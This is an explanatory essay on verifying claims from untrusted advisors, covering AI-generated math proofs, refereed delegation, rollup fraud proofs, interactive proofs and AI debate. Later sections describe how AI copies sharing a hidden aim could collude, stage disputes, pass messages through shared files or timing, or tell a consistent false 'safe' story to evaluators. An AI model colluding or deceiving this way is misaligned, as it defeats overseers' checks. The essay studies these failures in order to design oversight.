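A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results on open problems by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard even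 to solve approximately. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI estimated that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised fourteen others. The blogger thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the withdrawn manuscripts belonged to a group without Lean proofs. Reports differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside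 experts. It doesn't matter to the asker who found the error, because the sign is wrong either way.

The other 58% of the main results depend on human readers. Reading a proof may not count as a check in the sense used so far, because it can take more work than producing the proof did. The model used about three hours of premium computing on each result, whereas experts typically need months or years to review a major one, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one of the seven had a Lean proof. The mathematician Alex Townsend said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

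In late November Infobae reported, citing The Conversation, that OpenAI had also corrected manuscripts whose errors invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was worried about the results without Lean proofs.

A Lean proof still leaves some things for people to check. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will accept the proof with a warning. Quartz (2026) reported that ten proofs OpenAI had published in August contained no such gaps. An author can also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, and in the worst case, that axiom could be the theorem itself. Both are easy to detect because Lean can list everything a proof assumes.

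It is harder to check that the formal statement means what the asker had in mind. Suppose someone asks whether any cube is the sum of two other cubes, and an advisor returns a Lean proof that there are natural numbers x, y and z with x³ + y³ = z³. The proof is valid, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 1³ = 1³. But the asker meant positive numbers, for which the answer is no. The problem is easy to spot in a statement this short. It would be harder to spot in the claimed proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture in OpenAI's release, because statements in that area rest on many layers of definitions that only specialists can read.

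An asker who can't read the formal statement has to ask others whether it is the right one, and no certificate settles that. The asker must again compare opinions, with all the limits of voting, though on a much smaller question than whether the whole proof is correct. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that Lean also doesn't help decide whether a result is new or important.

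### Showing that something exists and showing that it doesn't

Many certificates work in only one direction. In the seventeenth century Fermat believed that every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 was prime. The first five, 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, are prime, but in 1732 Euler showed that the next, 4,294,967,297, is 641 × 6,700,417. Checking that one multiplication is enough to refute Fermat's claim, though no list of examples could have proved it.

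Computer programs have the same asymmetry. Suppose a program has 40 on/off settings, which gives about a trillion combinations. If an advisor claims that some combination crashes the program, they can name it and the asker can try it once. If an advisor claims that no combination crashes it, the asker would have to run the program about a trillion times, unless someone finds an argument that covers all the combinations together. Most computer scientists believe that some claims of the second kind have no short proof, but nobody has proved this.

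Primality is one exception. The claim that 101 is prime means that it has no factors except 1 and itself, yet it has a short certificate, of a kind found by the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt. The certificate consists of the number 2 and the prime factors of 100, which are 2 and 5. The asker checks that 2¹⁰⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 101, but that 2⁵⁰ and 2²⁰ (the exponents are 100/2 and 100/5) leave 100 and 95. Together, these facts imply that the powers of 2 leave 100 different remainders before they repeat, so these remainders include every number from 1 to 100. No power of 2 shares a factor greater than 1 with 101, so none of the remainders does either, and 101 is prime. For a larger number, the certificate must also show that the primes it lists are prime.

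Pratt's certificate exists because mathematicians know a lot about the structure of prime numbers. A Lean proof can make other claims of absence checkable, such as "no counterexample exists", if someone finds an argument to formalise. A claim that something exists is easy to check only if the advisor has found it. GIMPS's volunteers often know that a number has factors without knowing any of them, so the project needed Pietrzak's proof.

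The asymmetry also affects how much we can infer when nobody finds a mistake. thezvi argues that the verification behind OpenAI's manuscripts must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find an error and have found few. This argument has some force, since a mistake in a proof is easy to confirm once someone points it out. But it depends on how many of the manuscripts people have read carefully. Infobae reported that Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found even the list of abstracts overwhelming.

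Suppose, for illustration, that a manuscript has a 30% chance of containing a serious error, and that a careful, honest reader would find and report such an error 90% of the time. If one such reader has read it and reported nothing, the chance of an error falls to about 4%. If there is only a 50% chance that such a reader has read it, silence lowers the chance of an error only to about 19%. If no such reader has, the chance of an error stays at 30%. So when the asker takes silence as evidence that there is nothing to find, soundness does require an honest advisor who has actually looked.

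## Can one honest advisor win a dispute when no short proof exists?

Most long computations produce nothing the asker can check quickly. If an advisor runs a simulation for a trillion steps and reports the final number, the asker can't test it the way it can test a factor. GIMPS's chains of squarings are an exception, because their algebra lets the asker merge two halves of a claim into one. For other computations, refereed delegation uses a second advisor in place of the algebra.

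### Halving a disagreement

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, showed that this works for any computation a server can feasibly run, provided that one server is honest. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Both advisors run the computation from the same starting point and report the result. If the results match, the asker accepts.
2. If they differ, the asker requests the state of the computation at the midpoint, meaning everything the computer holds in memory at that moment.
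3. If the two midpoint states match, the advisors must diverge in the second half. If not, they have already diverged in the first half. The asker keeps the half with the divergence and repeats step 2 on it.
4. When a single step is left, the asker runs it and rejects any advisor who got it wrong.

Suppose the computation starts with 5, and each step multiplies by 13, adds 7 and keeps the last two digits. Nora is honest, and Otto cheats at step 6.

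| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 5 | 72 | 43 | 66 | 65 | 52 | 83 | 86 | 25 |
| Otto | 5 | 72 | 43 | 66 | 65 | 52 | 84 | 99 | 94 |

The advisors answer 25 and 94, so the asker requests step 4, where both say 65. It then requests step 6, where they say 83 and 84, and step 5, where both say 52. They now disagree only about the step from 52. The asker works out 52 × 13 + 7 = 683, keeps the last two digits, 83, and rejects Otto's answer.

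Otto gets caught whatever he answers. At every stage, the advisors agree on the state at the start of the disputed stretch and disagree on the state at its end. Nora's states are all correct, so the starting state is correct and Otto's ending state is wrong. Once the stretch is a single step long, Otto is claiming a wrong result from a correct start, and the asker can detect this by checking that step.

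An eight-step computation takes three questions because 2³ = 8. A computation of 2⁴⁰ steps, about 1.1 trillion, takes 40 questions, and a computation a thousand times longer takes ten more.

A real computer's state may fill many gigabytes, so the advisors send hashes instead. A hash function turns any file into a short string, and with a good one nobody can feasibly find two files that give the same string. An advisor who has sent the hash of a state therefore can't present a different state later. The asker can also check the last step without the whole state. The advisor builds a Merkle tree by dividing the memory into blocks, hashing each block, then repeatedly hashing the hashes in pairs until one is left. To prove that a block belongs to the state, the advisor sends the block and one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree, or 12 hashes for 4,096 blocks. According to *Permissionless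 Refereed Tournaments* (2022), the asker's total effort grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps plus the logarithm of the memory size.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum also built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and ran it on commercial cloud servers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a single-round protocol that doesn't depend on hash functions. This protocol covers a narrower class of computations, roughly those that many processors can share efficiently.

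If both advisors lie, the asker may accept a false answer even after it finds a liar. Suppose Nora lies too, and both claim the first step gives 73 instead of 72. They then continue correctly until Otto makes a second error at step 6. The asker finds the error at step 6, rejects Otto and accepts Nora's answer, which is also false. The asker never checks step 1 because nobody disputed it.

### Many advisors

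With n advisors, the asker can repeatedly pick any two whose answers differ, hold a dispute between them and drop the loser. An honest advisor never loses, so after at most n − 1 disputes only the correct answer remains. One honest advisor in a thousand is enough, but the asker may have to hold 999 disputes.

Each advisor has to argue its own case, even though letting one speak for everyone who gave the same answer would save time. Otherwise, a dishonest advisor can give the correct answer, become the spokesman for it, and then lose on purpose by lying about a midpoint. Coutinho, who works on the blockchain project Cartesi, describes this attack in *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* (2024). He says the basic procedure identifies an advisor who lied, but doesn't show that the advisor's original answer was false.

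Cartesi's remedy, described in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, is to make each advisor commit at the outset to a Merkle tree of every state in the computation and prove that each midpoint it gives belongs to that tree. An advisor who has committed to the correct history can then sabotage it only by falling silent, in which case anyone else can step in and defend it. The asker can therefore hold a knockout tournament between histories. With a thousand histories, the tournament takes ten rounds, and the honest side plays one match in each.

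### Disputes about training a neural network

A company that pays someone else to train a neural network may want this kind of protection, since a dishonest supplier could cut the training short or insert a backdoor. Certificates for such work exist, but Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verde* that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work itself. Proving a single training step takes about 15 minutes for a network with 125 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

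Arun and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Gensyn AI, search for the disputed operation in two phases. The first finds the training step at which two suppliers diverged. Hashing a model with eight billion parameters takes about 15 seconds, too long to do after every step, so the suppliers save and hash perhaps 20 checkpoints. The asker finds the first checkpoint that differs. The suppliers then rerun the steps between that checkpoint and the previous one, saving 20 more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat this until a single step is left. The reruns add up to 1/20 + 1/400 + …, or less than 6% of the original training. With 100 checkpoints they would take about 1%, but the suppliers would have to store several terabytes.

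One training step of a large model is still too much work for the asker. The step consists of many operations in a fixed order, most of them matrix multiplications, so the suppliers send hashes of every operation's inputs and outputs, and the asker finds the first operation where the hashes differ. Sometimes the asker can then settle the dispute without any arithmetic, because one supplier has used the wrong operation or an input that doesn't match an earlier output. Otherwise the asker runs that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

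All this assumes that two honest suppliers get the same result, down to the last bit. Normally they don't, because computers round after each addition, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, for example, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But if we add the two fours first, 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Different graphics chips split long sums among their processors differently, so honest suppliers with different chips would end up in a dispute, and the asker would condemn at least one of them.

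Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a software library, RepOps, that fixes the order of the additions. They measured how much longer models took with it than with the usual software:

| Model | Graphics card | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama (1 billion) | T4 | 218% | 374% |
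| Llama (1 billion) | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama (8 billion) | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The asker also has to pay at least two suppliers, so training costs at least 3.3 times (2 × 1.67) as much as an unchecked run in the table's best case and at least 9.5 times as much in the worst. This is still far cheaper than a cryptographic certificate. The measurements cover only programs that run on a single chip with 32-bit numbers, whereas developers train large models on many chips and often at lower precision. Arun and colleagues leave support for many chips to future work.

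### Choosing the better of two models

A supplier can follow a training recipe exactly and still deliver a poor model, so rerunning the training can't show which of two models is better. In the protein example, only laboratory tests show which predictions are right. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti and colleagues, revised March 2026) gives a procedure in which the asker needs just one such test, provided that one of its two advisors is honest.

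A model's loss is the probability that it is wrong on a random input. For any ε greater than zero, the asker chooses a model whose loss is at most (1 + ε) times the better model's loss, except with a small probability that the asker can set in advance. If the better model is wrong on one in a million inputs and ε is 0.1, the chosen model is wrong on at most 1.1 in a million.

The asker only needs to compare the models on inputs where they disagree, since on the rest both are right or both are wrong. A random sample of disagreements is enough, and its size grows with 1/ε², which is 100 when ε is 0.1. But in this example the asker would have to run both models on about a hundred million random proteins to find that many. The advisors may have the computing power to search for disagreements, but a dishonest one could hand over only those where the model it favours is right.

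Canetti and colleagues prevent this with a method they call certifiable sampling, which again halves a disputed claim. Suppose each input is a string of 40 bits, giving about a trillion possible inputs, and the models disagree on 1,000 of them. The asker draws a random number from 1 to 1,000, say 617, and requests the 617th disagreement in numerical order. An advisor names an input and claims that exactly 616 disagreements come before it. It must then split the range of earlier inputs in two and give a count for each half. If the total is false, at least one of these counts is also false, and the other advisor points it out. They repeat this on the disputed half, about 40 times in all, until the claim concerns a single input, and the asker runs both models on that input. The same method establishes the total of 1,000 disagreements.

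The advisors then report the laboratory result for every protein in the sample. If their reports differ, the asker tests one of the disputed proteins. Whichever advisor got that protein wrong must be the liar, so the asker can use all of the other's results. This saves the asker many tests, but it can fail if both advisors lie, because one of them can tell the truth about the tested protein and lie about the rest. The honest advisor must still run the hundred or so tests that the asker avoids.

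The guarantee is weaker when some errors are worse than others, because one large error can outweigh many small ones. The asker then samples more often from the inputs where the predictions differ most, and the factor rises from 1 + ε to 3 + ε.

The honest advisor may also need an unrealistic amount of computing power. To identify the 617th disagreement, it has to know where all the earlier ones are. If it can only feed inputs to the models and observe the outputs, it may have to try every possible input (about a trillion for 40 bits and 10³⁰ for 100 bits). Canetti and colleagues prove that no general procedure with the (1 + ε) guarantee avoids this. Access to the models' code doesn't help in general either, unless some famous problems are much easier than experts believe. The work is manageable if each model depends on only a few known parts of the input, or if the asker tolerates a fixed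 amount of extra error, such as 1%, in which case ordinary random samples are enough.

The asker must also be able to choose what to test. Suppose it receives only random proteins with their laboratory results. A liar can then pretend that the worse model is always right, and the asker can't refute this until it receives a protein on which that model is wrong. To guarantee an extra error of no more than one in a million, the asker needs about a million results, even with an honest advisor.

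### Opponents with unlimited names

Cryptocurrency networks are a harder test of the claim that one honest advisor is enough, because anyone can join a dispute under any number of names and billions of dollars may depend on the outcome. Ethereum is a public ledger kept by thousands of computers that all repeat the same calculations, which makes it expensive to use. An "optimistic rollup" such as Arbitrum One processes transactions elsewhere and posts only the results to Ethereum. Each result stands unless someone disputes it within about a week. If someone does, a program on Ethereum takes the asker's role, guides the two sides through the halving and checks the last step. Developers call this a fraud proof.

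One honest person with a laptop can in principle protect everyone's money, but only if that person is paying attention and has a reason to act (*Looking for Attention*, 2025). *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) adds that a lone honest participant needs enough tokens to take part.

Coutinho argues that the last condition is a serious problem, both for his own project's method and for its rivals'. An attacker who gets a false result accepted may be able to steal everything in the system, while a successful defender gains none of it. The attacker can therefore afford to post many false claims under fake names. If the disputes run one after another and each lasts a week, a thousand fake names can delay the result for about 19 years. Cartesi's knockout tournament would reduce this to ten rounds, but people would still have to wait ten weeks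 for their money, which is a long time.

BoLD, the method Arbitrum uses, limits the delay by running all the disputes at once. The defender must pay for computing, transaction fees and deposits in every dispute, while the attacker can invent its states without computing anything. If the defender runs out of money, a false claim wins. Coutinho says this makes the system behave "not unlike majority token voting", possibly with an advantage for the honest side. Larger deposits increase that advantage but exclude poorer defenders. He calculates that giving the defender a ten-to-one advantage across BoLD's three levels of dispute would take a deposit of about $1 million at the top level, and a hundred-to-one advantage would take $1 billion.

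Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* lists deposits of 3,600 ETH (Ethereum's currency) for posting a result, and 555 and 79 ETH at the two lower levels. At $2,000 per ETH, the top deposit is worth about $7 million. Arbitrum chose these amounts so that an attacker pays ten times the defender's marginal costs, and estimates that defending against a $1 billion attack would take about $100 million. Coutinho reached the same figure for a ten-to-one advantage, but objects that someone has to have that money available. Arbitrum replies that defenders have about 6.4 days to pool their funds, get their deposits back when they win, and can watch for false claims without depositing anything. It also estimates that the computing for one sub-dispute costs about $2.50, so running out of servers is a minor concern compared with running out of funds.

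The honest share therefore matters again, but as a share of the money rather than of the advisors. By Arbitrum's figures, the honest side needs about a tenth of what the attacker spends. That is much better than needing a majority, but still far more than the cost of a laptop.

Paying defenders more might attract more of them, but Arbitrum gives them only 1% of the attacker's forfeited deposits. If the winner received everything, an attacker could delay everyone else and still recover its deposits by defending the correct result under another name. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) uses the rewards from each round of disputes to fund about twice as many disputes in the next. At that rate, a defender could face a thousand opponents in ten rounds without increasing its own deposit.

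The defender's costs also depend heavily on the design. The cryptographer Victor Shoup defends BoLD on Arbitrum's research forum: Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, compares a simpler version of it, with a single level of disputes, to Cartesi's later protocol, *Dave* (2024). Let T be the attacker's budget, B the deposit for each claim and P the cost of refuting one false claim. The attacker can make at most T/B false claims, so the defender needs no more than

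(T/B) × P + B.

This is smallest when B = √(TP), which gives 2√(TP). If the attacker has a budget of 3 million ETH and the refutation cost is 1.3 ETH, the best deposit is about 2,000 ETH and the defender needs about 4,000 ETH, or 1/750 of the attacker's budget. This estimate doesn't apply to the three-level version that Arbitrum One uses.

In Dave, the defender's costs grow even more slowly, with the logarithm of the attacker's budget, but delays are cheaper to cause. Shoup calculates that one false claim adds 1.75 days and eight add five days. *Dave* suggests a deposit of 3 ETH, which looks adequate under ordinary conditions but much too small during a rush to withdraw. If users were trying to withdraw a million ETH, a delay of 1.75 days would cost them about 200 ETH in lost interest. In reply to a reader, Shoup put the cost under ordinary conditions at only 1.4 ETH, or 24 ETH if the attacker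 targeted one very large withdrawal.

Shoup also suggests a way to avoid most of these costs. After about ten false claims, the defender would stop arguing and produce a cryptographic certificate for the whole disputed result. He estimates that the defence would then never need more than 1.8 ETH, however many false claims the attacker made. Producing certificates all the time could cost $14 million a year, but the defender needs one only when someone attacks. The main drawback is that everyone has to trust fairly new proof software. If the software works, one honest advisor with a few thousand dollars is enough again, because the asker can check the certificate directly.

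### Can opposed interests replace honesty?

The guarantees so far require an honest advisor, but a selfish one may work just as well if it profits from exposing the other advisor's lies. In *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019), the asker pays two selfish advisors a modest amount each if their answers match. If the answers differ, the asker holds a dispute and pays the winner much more.

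Suppose the advisors get $10 each if their answers match, the winner of a dispute gets $100 and the loser nothing, and the computation costs $4. Nora and Otto agree to save the $4 by sending the same made-up answer. If Nora keeps the agreement, she earns $10. If she does the computation and sends the true answer, she wins the dispute and earns $96. If Otto tells the truth, she earns $6 by also telling the truth and nothing by lying. Kong and colleagues prove that, with suitable payments, honesty is the only equilibrium, meaning the only situation in which neither advisor can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The asker must be able to hold a dispute but never needs to.

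Talking beforehand doesn't help the advisors, because each has a reason to break its word, but a binding agreement would. If Nora and Otto sign a contract that fines either of them $100 for breaking it, both will send the made-up answer and keep their $10. An owner who controls both advisors could earn more by staging a dispute between two false answers, as when Nora and Otto both started from 73, and collecting the winner's $100. Two copies of an AI model that share a hidden aim might do the same, even if their developer rewards each for defeating the other.

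Economists have studied a similar question about advisors who can hide facts but can't forge them. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that a well-informed and sceptical asker may not need competing advisors. Suppose every house for sale has an inspection score from 1 to 10, which the seller may show or hide. A seller with a 10 will show it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 9, so sellers with a 9 show theirs too, and so on down to the lowest score. One selfish advisor reveals everything in this case, because the buyer knows that the score exists and that every seller wants to look good.

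Milgrom and Roberts found that without such knowledge, competition between advisors is not generally enough, but it can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary of the condition, all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one advisor wants it known. That advisor must be able to prove the truth but doesn't have to be honest in general.

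Often an advisor can prove only part of what it knows. The economists Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi found in 1995 that when advisors have conflicting interests, the asker can learn the truth with surprisingly little proof. The asker can simply believe a claim unless another advisor refutes it. A seller can hardly prove that a house has no damp anywhere, but an agent who wants the buyer to choose a different house can photograph any damp there is. If that agent has inspected the house and found none, the buyer has good reason to believe the seller. Debate between AI systems before a human judge relies on a similar conflict of interests.

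This result also fails if the opponents collude. Suppose hiding the damp is worth $30,000 to the seller, and exposing it would earn the other agent a $5,000 commission. The seller can offer the agent $10,000 to say nothing. Both are better off, and the buyer takes the agent's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. An opponent's self-interest protects the asker only if the liar can't afford to bribe the opponent.

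On Arbitrum, the reward for defeating a $1 billion attack would be about $10 million. The attacker might hope to steal several billion, so it could easily offer a bribe larger than the reward. But it would have to bribe everyone who might come forward, including people whose own savings are at risk, and it can't know who they all are because anyone can join. That same openness lets the attacker invent a thousand names. An asker who admits only two advisors of its own choosing avoids fake names, but a single bribe is then enough to silence the opposition.

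## Can an asker learn the truth from advisors who are all dishonest?

A refereed dispute doesn't protect the asker if a bribe or a shared aim leads both advisors to lie. A certificate still would, but many questions have no short one. In the 1980s and early 1990s, computer scientists found that for many of these questions, an asker can almost always reject a false claim even if every advisor is lying, as long as the advisors can't predict what it will ask them. The advisors can still withhold the truth, so the asker is guaranteed soundness but not completeness.

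### One advisor and unpredictable questions

Suppose an advisor claims that two computer networks, each with ten machines, have different layouts. This means that no relabelling of the machines in the first network turns its list of connections into that of the second. Ten machines can be relabelled in 3,628,800 ways, and the number grows very quickly for larger networks. The asker can test the claim without trying any of them:

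1. Toss a coin in secret to choose one of the networks.
2. Relabel its machines at random and show the advisor the result.
3. Ask which of the two networks it came from.

If the layouts differ, an advisor with enough computing power can always tell which network was relabelled. If the layouts are the same, the relabelled network is equally likely to have come from either, so the advisor can only guess. A false claim passes all 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. Procedures like this are called interactive proofs. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) mentions this problem as one that has an interactive proof but no known short certificate.

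Interactive proofs also work for the program with 40 on/off settings, where an advisor claims that none of the trillion combinations causes a crash. The asker needs a logical formula that is true for exactly the combinations that cause a crash. The asker can then use a method by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, which turns the formula into arithmetic and tries values other than 0 (off) and 1 (on).

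For example, a program might have only two settings, a and b, and crash only when a is on and b is off. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the expression a × (1 − b) equals 1 for that combination and 0 for the other three, so its total over all four is the number of combinations that crash, which is 1. A liar claims that the total is 0.

1. The asker requests a formula for the total over both values of b, with a left open. The true formula is simply a, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, and the liar needs them to add up to 0. It sends 2a − 1 instead.
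2. The asker picks a random number for a, say 7. The true formula gives 7 but the liar's gives 13, so the liar must now defend a total of 13 for the case a = 7.
3. The asker requests a formula in b for that case. The true one is 7 − 7b, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7. The liar sends 10 − 7b, whose values add up to 13.
4. The asker picks a random number for b, say 5. The liar's formula gives −25, but the asker works out that 7 × (1 − 5) is −28 and rejects the claim.

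Each lie forces the liar to tell another about a simpler formula, until the asker can check the last one without help. The liar escapes only if a false formula has the same value as the true one at the number the asker picks. Here both formulas are straight lines, and two different lines meet at most once. Longer logical formulas give curves, which can meet more often. *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (Babai, Fortnow and Lund, 1991) puts the liar's chance of escaping at no more than dm/N, where m is the number of settings, d is the highest power of any setting, and N is how many numbers the asker can pick from. With 40 settings, powers up to 100 and a billion numbers, this is four in a million. The asker needs 40 rounds instead of a trillion runs of the program.

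Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computation takes. Theorists call this class of problems PSPACE. It includes working out which player can force a win in many board games.

The honest advisor may need enormous computing power, since it has to add up the results for all trillion combinations. The asker also needs a formula that still makes sense when a setting is 7. A person can say whether a program behaves badly with a setting on or off, but not with the setting at 7, so the method doesn't work when the answer depends on human judgement.

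### Two advisors in separate rooms

Ben-Or and colleagues gave the asker a second advisor. The advisors may agree on any strategy beforehand, but once questioning starts they can't communicate or see each other's questions. Ben-Or and colleagues compare this to checking the alibi of two suspects who prepared it together and are now in separate rooms.

Suppose some radio transmitters have to share three frequencies, which we can call red, green and blue. A link between two transmitters means that they would interfere if they used the same one. The advisors, Ida and Sam, claim that there is a way to assign the colours so that no link joins two transmitters of the same colour. Mathematicians call this a three-colouring. In each round, the asker does the following:

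1. It picks a link at random and asks Ida for the colours of both ends.
2. It picks one of those two ends at random and asks Sam for its colour.
3. It rejects the claim if Ida's two colours are the same, or if Sam's colour differs from the one Ida gave for that transmitter.

If a three-colouring exists and both advisors answer from it, they always pass. Suppose there are four transmitters, A, B, C and D, and every pair interferes. Three colours aren't enough, so the claim is false. Sam plans to say that A is red, B green, C blue and D red, which works for every link except A–D. If the asker picks that link, Ida must name two different colours, so she says that A is red and D is green. The asker catches the lie if it asks Sam about D. Ida doesn't know which end the asker will ask Sam about, and Sam doesn't know which link the asker asked Ida about. The asker picks A–D one time in six and then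 D one time in two, so it catches the lie with probability 1/12 per round. Over 50 rounds, the chance that it catches the lie at least once is about 98.7%.

For a network with E links, the asker catches a false claim with probability at least 1/(2E) per round, whatever the advisors do. The proof is short:

- Sam hears only the name of one transmitter, so his plan for the round amounts to a complete list with one colour for each transmitter.
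- If no three-colouring exists, this list gives the same colour to both ends of at least one link. The asker picks such a link with probability at least 1/E.
- On that link, Ida can name the same colour twice, and the asker rejects the claim. If she names two different colours, at least one of them disagrees with Sam's list, and the asker checks that end with probability at least 1/2.

Choosing a plan at random doesn't help the advisors, because the bound holds for every plan they might choose. With 20 links, the asker has at least a 1 in 40 chance of catching them in each round, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. They escape detection for 200 rounds with probability at most (39/40)²⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the asker catches a false claim more than 99% of the time. Babai and colleagues point out that in a closely related test, the advisors may even talk between rounds.

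Within a round, though, a single message between advisors ruins the test. If Ida could tell Sam "A–D, and I said D is green", he would say green too. Asking one advisor both questions fails for the same reason. In *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, Chen, McCauley and Singh note more generally that if every advisor sees every message, several advisors are no more useful than one.

With only four transmitters, the asker could request the whole list of colours and check it. Separate questioning is more useful when the list is too long to read, as it would be for a network of 2¹⁰⁰ transmitters described by a short rule. The simple test isn't enough there, because a random link would almost never be the bad one. Babai and colleagues therefore make the advisors answer from an encoded version of the list, in which one error changes so many entries that random questions are likely to find it.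 Similar encodings let a reader check a long written proof from a small sample. They proved that two separated advisors can establish any claim whose certificate is at most exponentially long, a class called NEXP. Some of these claims provably have no certificate short enough to read.

This result surprised researchers, who had suspected that separated advisors couldn't even prove all claims like "no combination of settings crashes the program". The second advisor helps so much because a lone advisor can adapt each answer to the questions so far, while Sam has to answer as if from a list written in advance. Ben-Or and colleagues showed that having more than two advisors doesn't extend the class.

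Completeness needs two honest advisors here, although soundness needs none. Sam can block a true claim by naming wrong colours, and the asker will then reject it even if Ida is honest, so a rejection doesn't show that the claim is false.

Chen, McCauley and Singh avoid this problem by paying the advisors jointly. Suppose the asker pays $10 for a "yes" that survives the questioning, $5 for a "no" and nothing for a "yes" that fails. If the 20-link network has a three-colouring, the advisors earn most by saying yes and proving it. If it doesn't, a "yes" earns them about six cents on average, so they earn more by saying no. Either way, the asker learns the truth from advisors who care only about money. But a saboteur with another motive, such as gaining more than $10 from a wrong answer, can still mislead the asker.

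### When a false story is consistent

The colouring test works because, when the claim is false, every complete list of colours breaks the rule at some link. Most lies are easier to keep consistent. Two suspects who went to the cinema on Monday can claim they went on Tuesday evening, rehearse the film, the seats and the walk home, and answer nearly every question consistently. An interrogator has to find a question on which their story conflicts with outside evidence, such as the cinema's ticket records.

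Asking Ida and Sam the same question, "What colour is A?", would be just as useless, because they would agree every time, whether or not a three-colouring exists. Agreement is good evidence only if the advisors would find it hard to agree on a false claim.

The question "Is this AI system safe to deploy?" has the same problem. Advisors who want to hide a danger can all tell the same consistent story, that the system passed its evaluations and showed no warning signs. An asker can still catch careless lies about details, such as which tests someone ran and when. But no known set of questions guarantees that a false answer of "safe" will lead to a contradiction, as a false colouring must.

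Copies of one AI model add little as voters, because they tend to share the same faults and aims, but they can be as useful as strangers when the asker keeps them separate. The two-advisor test already allows the advisors to plan everything together, and having identical weights is equivalent to planning very thoroughly. Two dishonest copies that claim a three-colouring for the four transmitters still face at least a 1/12 chance per round of being caught. An asker can also separate copies more easily than people, by starting each copy afresh, showing it one question and ending the session.

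Copies are better liars than people, however, on questions that have a consistent false story. Two suspects must agree in advance on the colour of the taxi, but two copies that each invent a colour on the spot may well choose the same one.

The copies must also have no way to communicate. Copies that can write to the same files or use the same online tools may be able to pass messages, and a carelessly worded question can reveal to one copy what the asker asked the other. Babai and colleagues note that even the timing of messages could carry information, which the asker can prevent by fixing the order and time of every message in advance. Even without exchanging messages, advisors who share entangled quantum particles can coordinate their answers in ways that no prior agreement could match. Ito and Vidick (2012), in *A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers*,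 show that a suitably designed proof withstands this coordination and still covers all of NEXP.

### Cross-examination in a debate

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. The idea has a precedent in a model by Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, which Ben-Or and colleagues summarised in 1988. The asker in that model has several advisors, all but one of whom may be dishonest. Two advisors are enough to settle any problem in PSPACE.

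A board game shows how an asker can learn the truth from advisors who are all dishonest. If one advisor says that White can force a win and the other denies it, the asker lets them play out the position, with the first advisor as White. Whichever advisor is right can win by playing perfectly, and the asker only has to recognise the winning position at the end.

One advisor who might be lying can settle the same problems as a debate by doing arithmetic on a formula that still makes sense when its variables are set to numbers like 7. Debate doesn't need such a formula, so a human can judge its final position. Theorists represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but that nobody can rewrite as a formula. Hartmanis, Håstad and colleagues (1992) proved that for almost all oracles, interactive proofs with one advisor no longer cover PSPACE, and that the same holds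 for separated advisors. Debate still covers PSPACE, but it needs one debater who is honest or has a reason to act honestly.

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI staged debates between people and found that plain debate has trouble with ambiguity. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It says three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the first part, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5; if the opponent challenges the second, it lists 5 and 7. Each part sounds fine, but the debater has counted 5 twice. This mistake is easy to explain, but in a long technical argument the judge may not have time to read precise definitions of every term.

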